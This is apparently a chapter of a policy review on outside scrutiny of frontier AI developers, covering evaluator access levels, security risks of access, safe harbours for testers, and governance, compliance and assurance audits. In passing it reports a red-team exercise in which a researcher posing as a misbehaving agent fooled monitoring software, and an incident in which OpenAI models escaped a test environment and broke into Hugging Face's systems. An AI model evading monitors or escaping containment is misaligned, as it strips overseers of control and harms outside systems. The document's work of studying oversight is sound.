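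Gyges is right about the authority, but the conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check goes further than the evidence. METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reports, though that criticism only has an effect if someone acts on it. The social ties are also a problem, but banning them would exclude many of the few people who can do the job. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds is probably better. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though it chose all three evaluators itself.

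Giving outsiders access to a model or its training details conflicts with security, because each person with access is another possible source of leaks. METR has disclosed two security incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Evaluators with deeper access will be more attractive targets, so they will have to spend part of their budget on protecting what they are shown.

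Thorough testing can also conflict with safety, as it did in AISI's exercise with Mythos 5. Testers can often learn the most about what a model will do by removing its safeguards and making the situation as real as possible, but doing so can also cause damage. Legal protection for good-faith testing should therefore come with rules for containing the tests.

### Scrutiny before and after release

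Anderljung and colleagues want outside scrutiny to begin during development, before release. Outsiders could run the tests that Shevlane and colleagues recommend to developers for use before and during training, and check whether the developer's safety measures are strong enough for the model. Their findings could affect whether training goes ahead and how well the company protects the model's weights.

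METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so that it could assess the risk from AI agents the companies were using themselves. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and acted as a misbehaving AI agent. METR (2026) reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find this very hard to do.

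Before release, outsiders can play the part of criminals, attack the safeguards and work out what customers need to know. After release, they can track how people use the model and what new abilities users discover. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer should use these findings to decide whether to add safeguards or, if it has not released the weights, withdraw the model.

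### Six months of testing

The paper's most specific recommendation is at least six months of external scrutiny or red teaming for frontier models before deployment, and longer as the risks increase. Anderljung and colleagues do not derive the figure from how long particular tests take. It matches the six months of evaluation GPT-4 received before its release, and is far less than the several years a new medicine or aircraft can get.

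The outside exercises of 2026 with known lengths were much shorter:

| Exercise | People or companies involved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Anthropic's agent monitoring, published in March | One METR employee | Three weeks |
| Assessment of agents used inside companies | METR with four developers | One-month window |
| Attacks on OpenAI's agent monitoring, published in October | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks |

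Three weeks is about a ninth of six months, but the comparison is indirect because none of these exercises tested a single model awaiting release. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, but its list of work gives only publication dates. Anthropic described AISI's test of Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch as brief. Nothing in this record suggests that six months has become normal.

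Release schedules would make the recommendation difficult to follow. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after it announced Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5 came out after the middle of July 2026, and METR had published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 by 22 September. At that pace, successors would overtake a model held back for six months. A company would lose a lot of business if it was the only one to follow the recommendation, which is a good argument for applying such a rule to every developer at once.

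Calendar time may also be the wrong measure. One person with a login for six months could achieve less than ten people with full access for six weeks. Evaluators who are inside the company throughout training can do much of the work before the model is finished, which delays the release less. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing is inadequate as a framework for managing risk, since a model can be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it. A rule that specified the required tests and access, with a minimum time for finding surprises, would be more useful than one that specified only six months, though three weeks would still look short for most models.

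### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called "Model 2". In one section, Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. It argues, among other things, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic failed to notice, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

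In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was low. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

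So METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not most of its reasoning. The remaining argument rests on what the July models were unable to do, and it may not hold for their successors. METR had already evaluated a newer model when it published the review on 20 October.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this. Even thin access can therefore be valuable, but the arrangement did poorly on several of the ASPIRE requirements:

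| Requirement | The October review | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal document | Weak |
| Searching attitude | Reviewers challenged the methods but ran no new tests for the review | Good attitude, little opportunity |
| Proportionality | A lightweight review of a claim about catastrophic harm | Poor |
| Independence | Anthropic controlled the material and could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing | Weak terms, good conduct |
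| Resources | Three authors, with results 14 weeks after the date the report covers | Probably too little, too late |
| Expertise | Specialists in testing AI agents who had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports | Strong |

Reviewers had had better access when the models were weaker, though proportionality would have required access to improve as the models became more capable. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, as well as other material, for its October 2025 review (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 using non-public evidence from Anthropic, its own measurements of the model and early results from unreleased tests.

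Anthropic's power to veto publication deserves more attention than the fact that it did not use it. If a company can block publication, the public sees only the reviews it allowed and can't tell whether there were others. METR states that it made only minor edits during Anthropic's checks and changed none of its conclusions, which is reassuring about this particular review.

Anthropic had announced better terms before the review appeared, but the reviewers had started work before the change and did not benefit from it. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees now have access comparable to that of Anthropic's staff and can publish without a veto. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

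METR published two high-access assessments on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and listed in general terms what it couldn't discuss. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment for much of that assessment's argument, which makes METR's independence from Anthropic more important.

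## Deciding what access outside evaluators need

A developer that agrees to give outsiders access still has to decide what kind. METR's access to Anthropic, for example, has ranged from a single internal document to nearly the same access as the company's own staff. GovAI's work on this question began with a study of what safety researchers used and what they lacked.

### What researchers use

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, looked for the least access that would still let outsiders do their work. In April 2023 Bucknall collected safety papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added relevant papers that cited them. He recorded what access the researchers had used in all 66 papers, and interviewed 12 researchers about what they needed. The study sorts access into five kinds:

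| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | Research that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically and collect the outputs, sometimes with the probability of each possible next word | Most tests of behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data | Work on making models safer, and tests for abilities that appear only after fine-tuning |
| Inspecting | Read the weights, or the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) | Interpretability, which tries to explain how models work inside |
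| Modifying | Change the internals while the model runs, for example by switching off one part | Interpretability |
| "Meta" | Learn about the training data and methods, or compare related models | Explaining why a model has an ability |

Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied entirely on an API, but none of the 19 on alignment or the 25 on interpretability did. Company researchers had internal access to the models they studied in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics had it in one of their 18.

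These counts show what access the researchers had, which may differ from what they needed, because projects that nobody could carry out produced no papers. The interviews partly fill this gap. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, said access had been a major factor in which projects they pursued.

### Why a commercial interface is not enough

An ordinary API was good enough for many evaluations in 2023 because they only measured what a model did, but it was much less useful for explaining the results. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a study by Wei and colleagues on instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues left out an obvious comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned relative, InstructGPT, because they could not tell whether the tuning was the only difference, or even whether the two had the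 same base model. A short statement from OpenAI could have settled these questions, which more prompts would not have answered.

Other studies need the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only API access failed. With so few teams, skill or luck could explain some of the difference.

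Commercial models also have safeguards that interfere with testing. In the online discussion of Nardo (2026), *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee wrote that always working under Claude Fable's safeguards would badly hamper METR's measurements of how well AI does AI research. Another commenter said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no version of Fable without the restrictions on such research. For METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, however, OpenAI provided a version without safeguards.

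Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a separate "research API" with five additions to the usual service:

- information about each model's size, training data and fine-tuning
- output probabilities, and control over how the model picks each word
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning, with details of the method
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

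Some of this information is sensitive, since even a model's size can give competitors a target. The paper therefore proposes reserving the deepest access for the most trusted researchers, and suggests that a board independent of the company's own research could decide on each project.

### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not spell out what that means. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a way to fill the gap for dangerous capability evaluations. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine the three into Access Levels (AL) 1 to 3. Each level includes everything in the one before:

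| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "Black-box" prompting, including versions without refusals or filters, and a view of the model's written reasoning | "Grey-box" access, with fine-tuning on the evaluator's data and output probabilities | "White-box" access, with full view of the internals and fine-tuning towards any objective |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how the safeguards work | Tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
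| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability where the release depends on the results |
| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The bottom row is the paper's interpretation of the code, which recognises all three standards as ways of being "appropriate". Best practice means what developers generally accept, the state of the art goes further, and more innovative methods go further still. The paper compares these definitions with the code's detailed requirements and companies' disclosures. OpenAI, for example, had already offered fine-tuning and output probabilities, so these are in AL2. White-box access is in AL3 because nobody had publicly tried giving it to outside evaluators on a closed model.

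The match is least convincing at the lowest level, AL1, which reflects the code's requirements reasonably well but developers' practice poorly. Its 20 days come from the code's text, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance. They think frontier developers could clearly provide AL2.

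They doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Goyal and colleagues found that whether one kind of access can replace another depends on the task. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and their access to a model's internals. More queries and larger auditors helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by language models, initial access to the internals was crucial, but access to further layers added little. None of these tasks tested for dangerous capabilities, so the results do not establish how many extra queries would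 make up for a refusal to share the internals.

The levels concern access to a model, but some dangers lie in the systems around it. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. In September the GovAI-led paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposed giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, including access to staff, documents and internal systems. Developers would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request.

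### What each kind of access puts at risk

Security is the most common reason. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined it in a project supported by Google that drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and elsewhere. The resulting paper, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, lists seven kinds of security risk and one outcome, which it calls weaponisation. Its Access-Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each of them. Three of the types matter most here:

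| Risk | Prompting | Reading internals | Changing internals, including fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a working copy | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Manipulation, such as adding a backdoor | – | – | High |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
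| Access that outlasts the agreement | Medium | – | High |
| Weaponisation (use for real harm) | Medium | Medium | High |

"High" means that the attack would be much harder without this type of access, and "medium" means that the access helps but isn't the main route. The ratings are based on published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and don't measure how often anything goes wrong. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical.

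One of their examples did start with access for researchers. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outsiders, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of the weights, but it is little evidence about the risks of AL2, since evaluators can fine-tune a model and see its output probabilities while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

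### A request to fine-tune an unreleased model

Suppose a developer plans to let business customers fine-tune its next model. An evaluator asks to fine-tune the model on a set of virology texts before release, to find out how dangerous a customer could make it. This is the riskiest type of access in the RUSI matrix, with four high ratings.

The first risk is manipulation, in which a model with a backdoor reaches the public. The RUSI paper's table of controls has no entry for this risk, but the developer can host a separate copy for the evaluator on its own servers and delete it afterwards, so that the changes never reach the version customers use.

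Jailbreaks are harder to rule out because the test is partly meant to remove the model's refusals. The developer can only contain the result. Hurel and colleagues suggest fine-tuning in an isolated environment, a limited time window and an agreement on how to report what the evaluator finds. They also suggest vetting evaluators and matching access to their clearance to guard against weaponisation. Logins that expire automatically keep evaluators from retaining access after the agreement ends.

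Theft, accidental exposure and stolen logins get medium ratings. The developer can block exports from the test environment, log every session and require hardware security keys. The evaluator must also protect its own files, because its virology texts and its notes on what worked could help an attacker even without the model.

The remaining risk is mostly that a vetted person misuses an isolated copy for a few weeks. The matrix probably overstates this risk, since its single row for changing internals covers both fine-tuning and full ability to rewrite the weights.

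If the developer refuses, the evaluator can still test a version without refusals or filters, as in AL1. This would show what the model can already do for someone who defeats its safeguards, but not what it could learn from data it has never seen. Charnock and colleagues say fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on a model's abilities. Without fine-tuning, a low score would be weak evidence that the model cannot help with a biological weapon.

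As a compromise, the developer could run the fine-tuning itself on the evaluator's texts. Bucknall and Trager also describe a proposal by OpenMined, a privacy technology group, in which the evaluator writes code against a mock version of the system and the code then runs remotely on the real one. Either approach would reduce the evaluator's contact with the model but make it harder to follow up a surprising result.

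In this case the developer should agree, because it is about to sell the same ability to customers, whom it will probably vet less carefully. A refusal would be easier to defend if the developer never planned to let anyone outside the company fine-tune the model, although someone who stole the weights could still do so.

Better technology may make such decisions easier. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model in which cryptography protected both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's test questions. The method still has to scale to the clusters of machines that the largest models need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers have not put in place all the secure testing infrastructure that is possible.

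### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Evaluators also use AI in their own work, and a developer's staff may have better models than anyone outside. On 1 July 2026 Cleo Nardo predicted that public models would lag 3 to 6 months behind the best internal ones, and that the resulting advantage for insiders would grow from 2 times to 60 times.

The lag is Nardo's own guess. The advantage comes from combining it with numbers from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress, for how much AI will speed up software research:

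| Date in the forecast | Speed-up from the newest model | From one 3 months older | From one 6 months older | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 189 times |

The last column divides the newest model's speed-up by that of the older ones. The strongest part of the argument is that a fixed delay matters more as progress accelerates. The specific numbers are much less certain, because they assume that progress will accelerate extremely fast. Nardo put question marks next to the older models' figures for 2028 and expected the table to overstate the gap, because more of outsiders' work is the kind that AI speeds up less.

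Delay is one cause, but Nardo is more worried that companies will never release their best models. Nardo also lists safeguards, prices, usage limits and the lack of fine-tuning as causes. The record since then is mixed. In mid-July, Anthropic's best internal model was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5, but only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

An evaluator may have permission to study a new model but not to use it as an assistant, and Nardo's argument is mainly about use. The investigation at OpenAI showed why such use matters, because the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Developers could reduce this problem by letting evaluators work with the same models as their own staff.

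### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Evaluators with a contract can negotiate legal protection before the work starts, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend. Researchers who test public models on their own initiative are less protected, because developers can suspend their accounts for breaking the terms of service or take them to court. Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a review of seven leading developers, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The brief recommends safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

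American law only partly protects outside evaluators. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting round technical locks, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits some kinds of unauthorised access to computers. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, joined others in asking for clear protection for AI research under Section 1201, as its *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* recounts. The decision on 28 October 2024 gave researchers some helpful clarification but no exemption, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Section 1201 has a safe harbour for security research, but someone who breaks encryption to study another problem, such as bias, probably still risks liability.

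Companies can fill some of the gap themselves. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard promise for them to adopt, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company exempts good-faith researchers from terms of service that would hinder their research, and agrees not to sue or report them. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so if a test damages somebody else's computers, as AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 did, the owners can still sue the researcher.

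## Auditing a developer and its safety framework

An evaluator with full access to a model can find out what the model is able to do, but learns little about who decides to release it or whether those people follow their own rules. A developer that commissions "an audit" should therefore settle in advance which of these questions it wants answered:

| Question | Type of assessment | What the assessor examines |
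|---|---|---|
| Is the model safe enough? | Model audit | The model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards |
| Is the company well run? | Governance audit, or the company's own internal audit | Decision-making, responsibilities, risk management |
| Is the safety framework good? | Adequacy review | The thresholds and safeguards, and the evidence for them |
| Does the company follow its framework? | Compliance review | Records, staff and systems |

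A model audit and a compliance review of the company can easily have different results. Suppose a framework requires two executives to read the test results before a release, and the company releases a harmless model before they have read them. The company would fail the compliance review even though its model would pass the audit.

### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers of auditing, covering the developer, the model and the products built on it. It has no separate layer for safety frameworks because it came out in February 2023, seven months before the first pilot of one.

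The governance auditor checks whether the developer's procedures can catch the risks of language models, compiles a dated record of how the developer built the model, and maps who is responsible for what. This requires very deep access, including to staff, premises, internal documents and training data. Managers and directors get the full report, while regulators and customers might get selected parts.

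The model audit takes place after the initial training, before anyone adapts the model for a particular use. A general-purpose model has no single use to test it against, so Mökander and colleagues recommend testing characteristics that are relevant to real harms, carry over to products built on the model, and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected prompts, truthfulness, and resistance to attempts to extract its training data. The auditor needs a developer's level of access to the model, but not to the company's internal processes.

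An application audit examines a product, such as a hiring tool. The auditor checks whether its purpose is legal and matches the uses the developer intended, then studies its effects on people before launch and continuously afterwards. Auditors usually need only public information and ordinary access.

Each layer produces information that the others need. Suppose a model auditor finds that a model often gets drug doses wrong, and the developer records this in the model's documentation. When another company builds a pharmacy chatbot on the model, the application auditor checks whether the design compensates for this weakness, perhaps by having the chatbot look up doses in a database. The developer can later use the chatbot's logs to see which errors still reach customers and improve the model. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a process for collecting and using such logs,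 because without one the same error could reappear in every product built on the model.

Mökander and colleagues want governance and model audits to be mandatory for every provider of language models, and application audits to be more selective. They don't settle who should carry out the audits, but list options ranging from private firms to an international organisation. They also concede that ideas such as truthfulness are hard to measure. A model that does well on TruthfulQA, a test they suggest with 817 questions in 38 fields, may still be unreliable in a specialised field.

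Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI doubted that compliance checks alone could provide adequate assurance, partly because standards for language models did not yet exist. Auditors can now check a company against its safety framework, but each company writes its own.

### An audit team that answers to the board

Mökander and colleagues insist on outside auditors because an internal team might collude with the people it audits, and managers might ignore its advice. Their co-author Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund) of GovAI also argued for having an internal team in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). By "internal audit" he means a permanent team that assesses whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board of directors, not to senior managers. The term doesn't cover every check a company runs on itself.

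His argument uses the Three Lines Model, which is popular in finance. The staff who build and sell products are responsible for managing the risks. Risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and tell the board how far it can trust their reports. For example, a chief risk officer might report that a model poses little risk of cyberattacks, and the head of internal audit would tell the board whether the method behind that estimate was sound.

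Internal auditors at an AI company could look for evaluations that nobody had run. They could also sit in on discussions of test results, since researchers who want to release a model may play down bad news. To check whether the company follows its safety framework, they could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. Employees could raise concerns with the auditors, who would be independent of management. Because the auditors would work inside the company, sensitive information would be easier to keep confidential.

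Directors depend heavily on what executives tell them. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI, where the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and some of its members then had to resign. They reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information. Schuett admits it is hard to tell whether an internal audit team would have made a difference. The case also shows a limit of his proposal, since better information helps only if a board has the power and will to act on it.

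Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, although well-run companies may simply be more likely to have an internal audit team. An audit that finds flaws in a risk assessment could also delay a release by weeks or months. Managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett recommends hiring from both fields and using outside auditors as well. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself.

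Schuett's paper left open how a company should set up such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what the team should cover beyond tests of models, how much technical information it needs, whether its members should come from inside or outside the company, and how often it should carry out audits.

### Grading a safety framework

GovAI's main tool for judging whether a framework is any good is a grading rubric. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set out seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more concrete:

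| Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | How difficult are the commitments to meet? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
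| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Can the responsible staff do their job? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review, implementation audits |

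Each criterion gets a grade from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). To get an A, the framework must fully satisfy the criterion, leave only marginal room for improvement and reflect an effort that clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework covers the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses, and an F means almost every part needs work.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in spring 2025, can illustrate two of the criteria. On external scrutiny, Anthropic had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews, which the rubric calls implementation audits. Anthropic also said it would ask outside experts for input while developing and carrying out its capability and safeguard assessments, but only that it "may" ask them again before its final decisions. Both clauses about expert input concern particular models, whereas the rubric's criterion is whether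 independent experts review the framework itself. Based on these clauses alone, a C for external scrutiny seems fair.

The word "may" counts against the policy on transparency, because a reader can't tell when Anthropic would seek this further input. The clause about competitors' conduct is also vague, because careful readers could disagree about what counts as a serious risk to the world. Defining such terms would be more than a marginal improvement, so the policy can't get an A. It deserves a B or a C, depending on how fully the rest of it explains the company's commitments and reasons.

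Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade a safety framework. Independent experts could grade it in a survey, ideally with more than 20 respondents, or in a Delphi study. Auditors could also grade it with access to confidential information. Audits seem necessary for grading compliance and empowerment, since outsiders can learn little from a published policy about whether the developer's safety staff have enough time or can resist pressure from the product team.

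The rubric has no examples of good commitments, and Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders will have trouble telling the six grades apart. It also weights every criterion equally, which causes a problem they don't discuss. A framework with almost no commitments would be very easy to follow, so it could get an A for feasibility and perhaps for compliance too, but those grades are valuable only if the framework is also credible. Alaga and colleagues are therefore right to prefer separate grades to an overall score.

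### Checking whether a company follows its own rules

Homewood and colleagues give the most detailed guidance on outside compliance reviews. They expect the reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A good result could reassure customers, governments and the company's board. It could also reassure competitors, which is useful when companies set their safeguards partly by what others do.

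The reviews also create security risks. One study that the paper cites found 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties. An Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data. A company can reduce these risks by vetting reviewers, limiting what each one sees and logging the files they open.

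Employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or because a delayed release would cost them money. Anonymous interviews and whistleblower protection could help. Reviews also take managers' and lawyers' time, and may be too expensive for a small company. An internal review beforehand can lower the cost by finding the simpler problems.

Homewood and colleagues divide the design of a review into six choices, and suggest three versions of each:

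| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
| What they see | High-level sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also documents about procedures, and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
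| How they judge | By the framework's own wording | With a short list of controls | With a detailed list of controls |
| What the company discloses | That a review took place | The overall result in public, a summary in private | A summary in public, detailed results in private |
| How it uses the findings | No delays | Certain actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
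| When | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four accounting firms have experience with compliance reviews, risk management and sensitive information, but know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research have that expertise but had never done a compliance review. Combining both kinds of organization is therefore sensible, although it can make it less clear who is accountable for the result.

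How a reviewer judges a company greatly affects what the result means. Suppose a company commits to keeping a model's safety case accurate after deployment. Homewood and colleagues prefer to turn this commitment into controls that a reviewer can check, such as two designated monitors, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of these controls. If the reviewer only asked whether the safety case was accurate, the answer would depend heavily on interpretation.

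This makes the review more consistent, but a company could have both monitors and hold every meeting while its safety case was badly out of date. Reviewers should also read the safety case and compare it with recent test results. That takes technical knowledge, which is another reason to involve an evaluation firm. The paper also considers rating each process's maturity on a five-level scale, but concludes that this probably goes beyond a compliance review.

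Findings are much more useful if they can delay a step such as a release or the next training run. A company should decide which areas are "key" before the review begins, or it may decide afterwards that the areas it failed were less important. It should also time the review carefully, because staff may follow the rules more closely when they know one is coming. This is a weakness of annual reviews but an advantage of reviews before a major release. However, the company may resist a pre-release review because a bad result would delay the launch.

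Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version as their first review. The minimalist version is hard to recommend except as practice. Accountants would compare board minutes with loosely worded promises, no decision would depend on the result, and the public would learn only that a review had happened. Anyone who mistook that for a good result would be worse informed than before. Under the more ambitious version, outsiders would at least learn whether the company had passed.

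### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits that assess both a company's claims and its practices, and they want these audits to answer all four questions in the opening table. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The proposal applies to developers that keep their model weights private.

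They favor auditing the company as a whole mainly because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A public chatbot's good behavior is poor evidence of how an internal model with broader permissions will behave. A secure API does little good if thieves can copy the weights from a badly protected server. The company might also change a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit.

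Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is:

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it can detect | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Prompting several versions with safeguards on and off, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in the paperwork | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible in January 2026 |
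| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Partial access to internals, safety cases, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across departments | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
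| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence and repeat some of the company's tests, but still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they trust the company even less. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and the authors think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

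The cost estimates are very uncertain and may be too low for audits of AI agents, which produce enormous records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used roughly $400,000 in API credits to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The API credits alone were within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. An investigation of a serious incident is not a typical audit, but auditors who want to know what agents did will have similar amounts of text to examine.

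The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Auditors at those levels would need to be confident that the company had withheld nothing important, but a company can disable a safeguard or carry weights out of a building on a USB stick without leaving much trace. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model's weights. They covered methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

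The paper's roadmap has eight recommendations. Two concern technology: funding research into methods for the higher levels, and testing those methods at leading companies. Two more would increase demand for audits. Governments would require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses, and would settle whether ordinary insurance policies can exclude harm from AI. If insurers knew which AI risks they covered, they would have a reason to ask for audits. The other four address the quality and supply of auditors.

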